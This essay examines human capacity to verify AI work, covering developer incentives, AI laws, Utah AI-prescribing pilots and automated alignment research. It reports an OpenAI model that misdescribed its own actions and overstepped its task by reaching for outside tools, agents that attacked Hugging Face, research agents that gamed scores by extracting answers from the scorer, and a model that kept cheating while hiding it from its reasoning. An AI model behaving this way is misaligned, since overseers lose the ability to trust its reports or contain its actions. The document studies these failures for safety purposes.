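The check costs $8 million and prevents $24 million of expected harm, but it saves the developer only $2.4 million. Skipping it therefore leaves the developer $5.6 million better off but reduces the total gain by $16 million.

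The developer would choose to check if it bore at least $100 million of the harm, or if the check cost less than $2.4 million. Suppose $5 million of the check's $8 million cost is business the developer would lose to rivals during the delay. If the rivals had to pass the same check, the developer would keep that business. It would then choose to check if it bore at least an eighth of the harm, rather than a third.

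Catalini and colleagues argue that firms also check too little because checking produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, so each firm would like someone else to pay for it. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, careless firms can undercut careful ones. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and mandatory insurance, and expect AI companies to compete on how much risk they can insure. However, liability stops working when the harm exceeds what a company owns, because a developer worth $10 billion would lose the same amount in a $100 billion disaster as in a $10 billion one.

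### Testing the model

The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate either cost curve. Catalini and colleagues argue that people's capacity to verify strictly limits the value of AI work, but their core equations don't produce a shortage of that capacity. In the core model, the cost of verifying a task doesn't depend on how much other work people are verifying, so if the amount of AI work doubles, the amount of verified AI work doubles too. To produce a bottleneck, the model would need a queue, as in code review, or wages that rise as experts get busier. The paper mentions rising wages but treats the wage as given in the core model.

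The claim that verification stays tied to human time is partly a matter of definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes a test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead of verification. Whatever AI learns to check therefore no longer counts as verification, and only the human part remains. That makes the claim hard to refute, but it leaves open how large the human part will be. A Lean kernel that checks a proof in a few hours is verifying it in any ordinary sense. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that people can safely use AI-generated proofs and protein structures without understanding how the AI found them, because checking the answer is much easier.

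In the model, a firm that can't afford to verify AI work has a reason to use it anyway, but evidence from software is mixed. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved labour into review, without a significant rise in bug reports. The company He and colleagues studied behaved more as the model predicts and let more changes through without human review. Software firms lose customers over their own bugs, so they bear much of the harm and have good reason to check. A better test would compare products whose failures hurt the buyer with products whose failures hurt other people.

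### The argument over AI checkers

In the model, AI verification also gets cheaper as computing power grows, until it costs less than any expert. Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion because an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks. More work then counts as verified while alignment gets worse. They represent this with a penalty, κ, that multiplies the rate at which alignment decays. They assume κ is much greater than 1 but don't estimate it.

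A second AI reviewer still helps if it shares some of the first one's blind spots, though it helps less. In the earlier example, adding a reviewer with partly correlated errors cut the share of missed faults from 20% to 12%. The total harm rises only if people respond by checking less themselves or releasing more. If a developer doubled its releases because of the second reviewer, 24 faults would get through for every 20 that got through before.

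A developer can avoid this by planting faults, measuring how many the AI checker misses, and using that figure to decide how much to release. It can also have AI build checks that don't rely on an AI's judgement, such as a program that compares the clinic's records before and after each run. Neither method works well for advice whose effects take years to appear, because nobody knows which answers to count as faults, so the warning about false confidence still applies there.

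### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models a few weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was meant to complete complex tasks with less human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

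According to 吕, the model did worse than its predecessor on two important tests. It did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond its permitted task, including by trying to use outside tools and services. The two faults are worse together, because a user who relies on the model's own account may not find out what it did.

This delay happened because OpenAI had not managed to make a more independent agent that was also honest and stayed within its instructions, not because it was short of evaluators. The test results were clear before the release date, and more testing would not have made the model acceptable. By November the company was publishing results from a later model, GPT-6.2. That month it also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

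In the worked example, a developer that bears little of the harm releases anyway. OpenAI may have had more to lose than that developer, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and, TechSpot reports, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. Bad publicity and political pressure can make a developer bear more of the harm from a failure, but they may fade when public attention moves elsewhere.

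Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI's own rules show one reason for concern. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Even with these conditions, one developer's careless release could lower the standard at another.

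On November 30, OpenAI proposed a way to reduce this pressure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. Shared thresholds would reduce that disadvantage, as the common check does in the worked example. The proposal doesn't specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass them.

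### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI in medicine under agreements that temporarily change how state rules apply to them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by Nolla Health, whose system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system is being released in stages, can choose only from approved topical treatments, and does not handle severe acne.

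For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%. With 500, the limit would be 0.6%. This is probably good enough for a cream that might irritate the skin, since the physician can call the patient the next day, but it would not be for a drug that can kill.

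Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. In another Utah pilot, the state's Department of Commerce requires the company Legion to reach a set level of agreement before oversight loosens. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its system's first 250 decisions, which they review before the pharmacy gets the prescription, and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Monthly random samples follow. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass the first test only about 3% of the time. The two companies' systems do different jobs, so this doesn't mean Nolla's is unsafe. But a required level of agreement can stop a bad system, while a fixed number of patients only limits how many people it reaches before oversight loosens.

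An earlier pilot, by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for $4 each. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. Sampling lets the same physicians cover ten times as many prescriptions, but an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals will appear in the sample only about once in every 10,000 renewals.

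Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April that strongly recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot. The state defended the pilot the next day. According to Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Nolla worked with the board before launching, and outside physicians and dermatologists reviewed its plans.

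These agreements add checking capacity because a company can't expand until physicians have done the required reviews. But the agreements may not settle whether the pilots are legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

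### What the new laws add

A law can create demand for checking by making developers responsible for more of the harm they cause. It can also add capacity to check, for example by paying to train evaluators or giving them access to models. Recent laws on advanced AI mostly create demand.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents. OpenAI responded in May with a public framework that also covers the European Union's code of practice. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Published frameworks let outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised, but someone still has to do that work, and safety staff have to spend time writing the frameworks.

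Incident reports can add some checking capacity, because evaluators learn from real failures what to test for. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in actual use. If other developers can read sufficiently detailed reports, they can build similar tests without first having the same incidents.

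Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For comparison, Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or two person-years. Ten audits of that size each year would take 20 person-years. If qualified auditors could supply only 12 person-years, audits would become more expensive or less thorough. But the law passed in July 2026, so auditing firms have about a year and a half to hire and train people, and they know they will have customers.

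Since August, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The power to evaluate could get evaluators access that a developer would otherwise refuse, but the Commission still needs people to do the evaluations.

The size of a fine matters as well. The developer in the worked example gains $5.6 million by skipping its check. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which would not change that decision even if it were certain. If the developer's turnover were $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, and even a 2% chance of paying it would be enough to outweigh the gain. Both comparisons assume that the fines apply to a skipped check, which may depend on what the developer promised and what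 the law requires.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before release. That would directly add capacity for checking models, if governments pay enough to hire people whom AI companies also want.

### Resilience after release

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. If they are right, institutions have some time to prepare.

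There are good reasons to rely less on checks before release. 吕 reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it released Sonnet 5.5, that no set of evaluations reliably catches every way a model can fail. A developer's checks also cover only its own models, whereas a hospital that fixes a security hole is protected against any model that might exploit it, including one from a careless developer. Catalini and colleagues write that the safety training of leading models has proved extremely easy to bypass, even when the company keeps the weights private.

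Monitoring after release works best when each failure does little harm. If Nolla's system wrote 200 prescriptions a day and 1% were wrong, daily review would leave about two patients on the wrong treatment until the next day. But if an AI system helps someone shut down a power grid, the first failure may do most of the damage.

Preparing for such attacks can require a delay before release. OpenAI's October proposal describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. The window exists only if defenders get the new capabilities first, so someone has to hold back or restrict the general release. Resilience also spreads the checking from a few model evaluators to the many people who run hospitals, banks and power grids, but these people are already busy, and they have to test the repairs and read the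 alerts.

A check at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked it. Better defences at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out. Developers could also check models earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Someone would have to review those documents, and the most qualified people are often the evaluators already struggling to keep up with releases.

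## Automating alignment research

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is as short of qualified people as evaluation is. AI developers hope that AI will do much of this research, but somebody still has to judge whether the results are right.

### The plan

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that people only have to build an AI system good enough at alignment research to help them solve the rest of the alignment problem. If AI produced most of the work, researchers could concentrate on evaluating it, which he considers much easier than producing it. According to Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to follow this plan and gave it four years. The team broke up in 2024,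 and Leike moved to Anthropic.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automating alignment research might work. People first confirm that one AI agent isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. That agent helps gather evidence about a slightly more capable one, which helps with the next, and people hand over more of the research each time. Each round ends with an estimate of how likely the new agent is to be scheming. If the estimate is much too low, the developer puts a misaligned agent to work on the research, including the assessment of its successor.

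Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if no agent sabotages anything, because the agents' research could contain mistakes that look convincing.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

How easily people can catch such mistakes depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The first is work that can be scored, for example by how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. In the second, which he calls normal science, researchers run experiments and ask whether the test was fair, whether an explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. In the third, conceptual research, no experiment or formal proof could settle the question in time, so people can only think and argue about it. This third kind includes much of philosophy and part of any overall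 case that a model is safe.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a weak one of judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries. Research on making models more capable has many scores that measure progress, and it includes some normal science. Alignment research includes work that can be scored, normal science and conceptual research.

### Is checking easier than producing?

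Leike's case rests largely on everyday examples. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

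That agreement is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual share, they would agree on 62.5% of them. Both committees can also accept a paper that is wrong.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. A reader of his post offers a simpler case. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but it is very hard to confirm from the result alone that it is the product of two primes.

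In both cases, the checker receives a product without supporting evidence. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy. Another reader points out that a checker can reject any program that doesn't come with a manageable proof, much as Lean rejects a theorem without one. Wentworth has refuted the claim that checking is always easier, but people who delegate can often insist on work that is easy to check.

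His objection in the discussion below the post is harder to answer. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. A claim that software is secure, by contrast, covers every possible attack. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike notes that confirming a bug is much easier once an AI model has pointed it out. This helps, but confirming a hundred bugs doesn't show that there are no more.

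Carlsmith considers how evaluation could fail when an AI system does the research. The system might play to its reviewers' biases, cheat on the score, or produce work they don't know how to judge. People normally evaluate a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague. A detailed, consistent alibi, for example, is stronger evidence when the suspect would have struggled to invent it. Reviewers know less about how an AI system arrived at its results, so they have to rely more on the results themselves.

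These arguments carry different weight for each kind of work. For example, a training method to stop a model from flattering its users may take weeks to invent, while a benchmark can score it in minutes, as Leike would expect. But the developer wants a model that doesn't flatter anyone, and Wentworth's objection applies to that broader claim because the benchmark includes only some of the things users say. The main danger on Carlsmith's list is cheating, for instance by training the model on questions that closely resemble the benchmark's.

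Experiments take more skill to judge. Carlsmith cites one in which researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have called the training a success, but would have found the problem by also checking the model's actions. That check takes much less work than the original research, so Leike's principle holds for reviewers who think to make it, but Wentworth worries about the checks nobody thinks of.

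As an example of conceptual research, suppose an agent argues that a training method that prevents scheming in small models will also prevent it in a much larger one. A reviewer can read the argument in an hour but can't reliably judge it, because no experiment can settle the question before the larger model exists. Leike acknowledges that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work is real progress, and Carlsmith is most concerned about evaluation failing for this kind of research.

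He is still cautiously optimistic because he thinks developers can probably build an AI system that matches top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. They could then use huge amounts of automated experimental work to find better ways of judging conceptual arguments.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI agents' mistakes may be harder to find than those of human researchers. One is that training an agent on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier piece setting out Leike's plan, similarly objects that selecting research that looks promising also selects research that fools the reviewer.

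Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model being tested can see from the name what the test is for. And agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

Combining individually correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks a new agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer and runs ten tests. A safe agent always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the estimated chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

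Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any scheming agent pass. A scheming agent then passes all ten with probability

0.1 + 0.9/1,024 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the agent is scheming after ten passes is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. This is roughly 90 times the first estimate, although all ten results are the same. A thousand more tests with the same possible flaw could not bring the chance below 9%. A single test that works in a different way could do more, but someone has to suspect the flaw before they can look for such a test.

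Agents trained on the same data probably share assumptions, which makes hidden flaws of this kind more likely. Human reviewers also share assumptions. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but a developer who relies on a mistaken safety estimate may release the agent before that happens.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's experiments tested automation on problems where results can be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) describes giving nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

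The weak teacher was a small language model, and the student was a model with eight times as many parameters. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w),

where w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers, and a is its accuracy after training with only the teacher's help. If w is 60%, s is 80% and a is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

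Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. They did better when each started in a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

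The comparison favours the agents, who worked many more hours and could submit as many predictions as they liked for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods to the test, so 0.97 is probably too high an estimate of how well the best method would do on new questions.

They therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on other tasks. The better one also worked for judging mathematical answers and code, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they adapted a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, and that a better way of questioning it might help.

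The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the teacher and the student unnecessary. They extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

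The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Yet understanding and checking the agents' methods took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have. Leike, a co-author, was right in this case about how much work checking takes, but the researchers could trust the results only after trying the methods on new data. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them.

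### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a wider range of evaluations. Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

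Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%. They disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

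The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking). They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the success depended on people having already built several good tests of the same problem.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also wrote proposals for seven of the problems, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was picked from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

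Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. If random error has a standard deviation of two points, for example, the best of 20 identical submissions will score nearly four points too high on average. The true rate may be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision on suspected cases.

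Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to using one model to align its successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, while Anthropic's full training has to address many problems besides these ten.

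An alignment failure that nobody has identified has no benchmark, so agents can't work on it in this way. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make every attempt slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability.

### Stretching human judgement

AI may be able to help people evaluate research that they can't judge directly. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to make a false argument easier to recognise, since an opponent can point out where it fails.

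*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges and a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When both had the same information, results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

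A judge who lacks expertise is harder to help than one who lacks a fact, which a quotation can supply. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however well AI systems divided up the task and debated the details. Bowkis and colleagues add that breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions leaves some that experts still disagree about, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Existing forms of debate also lack a good way to combine answers that may share a flaw, as the ten tests above may.

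Weak-to-strong training is based on a different idea, that a model may learn more from imperfect supervision than its supervisor knows. Researchers can study this by training a model on problems they can check and testing it on harder ones they can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. But a scheming model could do good work until it reached those problems. Even without scheming, the result on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method that closes most of the gap in one setting may add nothing measurable in another.

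Carlsmith suggests testing such techniques on research whose answer is known to some experts but not to the judges or the AI. For example, physicists who don't work on string theory could try to reproduce recent results in that field with help from a model trained before those results were published. This would be harder for conceptual alignment research, where even experts often disagree about the answer.

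### Judgement, labour and computing power

AI developers disagree about how much AI has sped up research so far, and a shortage of checking is only one possible reason for a small effect. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, quoted by Kwa, the acceleration is mainly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

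Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good result from one of its Gemini 4 models to more computing power and organisational investment. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may describe different months or different measures of progress.

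Computing power could limit research even if agents had excellent judgement, because somebody has to run the experiments they propose. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research changes by a factor of

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is the increase in researchers' effective labour and C the increase in computing power. Doubling labour alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling computing power alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. If the formula is right, neither is a strict bottleneck, since more of either would help. The 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output that Kwa gets from his simplest model would speed up research by a factor of only 1.77. Computing power triples every year, by Kwa's figures, which adds another factor of about 1.6.

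Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms are better.

Alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. Each training run in the April experiment took less than two hours on a small model. A shortage of computing power might therefore slow capability research more than alignment research. Carlsmith warns that this advantage could disappear if alignment researchers had to compare different ways of training large models from scratch.

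### Which research speeds up more?

Other things being equal, automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research if a larger share of capability research can be scored reliably. Alignment research could then become much faster and still fall behind.

Suppose developing a new model and doing the alignment research for it each used to take 12 months. AI then makes work that has a usable score ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If 80% of the capability work but only 50% of the alignment work has such a score, Amdahl's law gives 3.4 months for the model and 6.6 months for the alignment research. When the model is ready, only about half of the alignment research is done. The developer could wait another three months or move people from capability work to alignment. If it does neither, it releases the model with less alignment research behind it than its predecessor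 had.

The percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect a difference in that direction. A capability researcher can run a benchmark and see whether the model has improved. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm in real use, and nobody can safely find out by letting it try. AI also learns best where answers are easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei considers the difference in difficulty between solving a problem and verifying a solution one of the most important ideas in AI, now that training with rewards works broadly. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike accepts that tasks such as choosing promising research directions might become the bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate them reliably. He suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try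 many more ideas.

There are several reasons to doubt the premise. In the August experiment, ten alignment failures had usable scores, and agents made progress on all of them. Capability research also needs judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean. Its scores can mislead too; Kaplan argues that one proposed measure of capability, how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. And companies that want AI to do biology or plan a business have to solve similar evaluation problems, so alignment researchers may be able to use their solutions.

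The difference in scores is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown, and so is how much computing power offsets it. A proposal from Bowkis and colleagues could help measure it. They suggest giving agents the notes and code from a research project completed after the agents' training data ends, and seeing how well the agents continue it. A developer could do this with matched projects from capability and alignment research, and have specialists judge the results without knowing which came from people. The measurement should include the specialists' time, because if agents finish in a day but experts need a month to check the work, the field has not become 30 times as fast.
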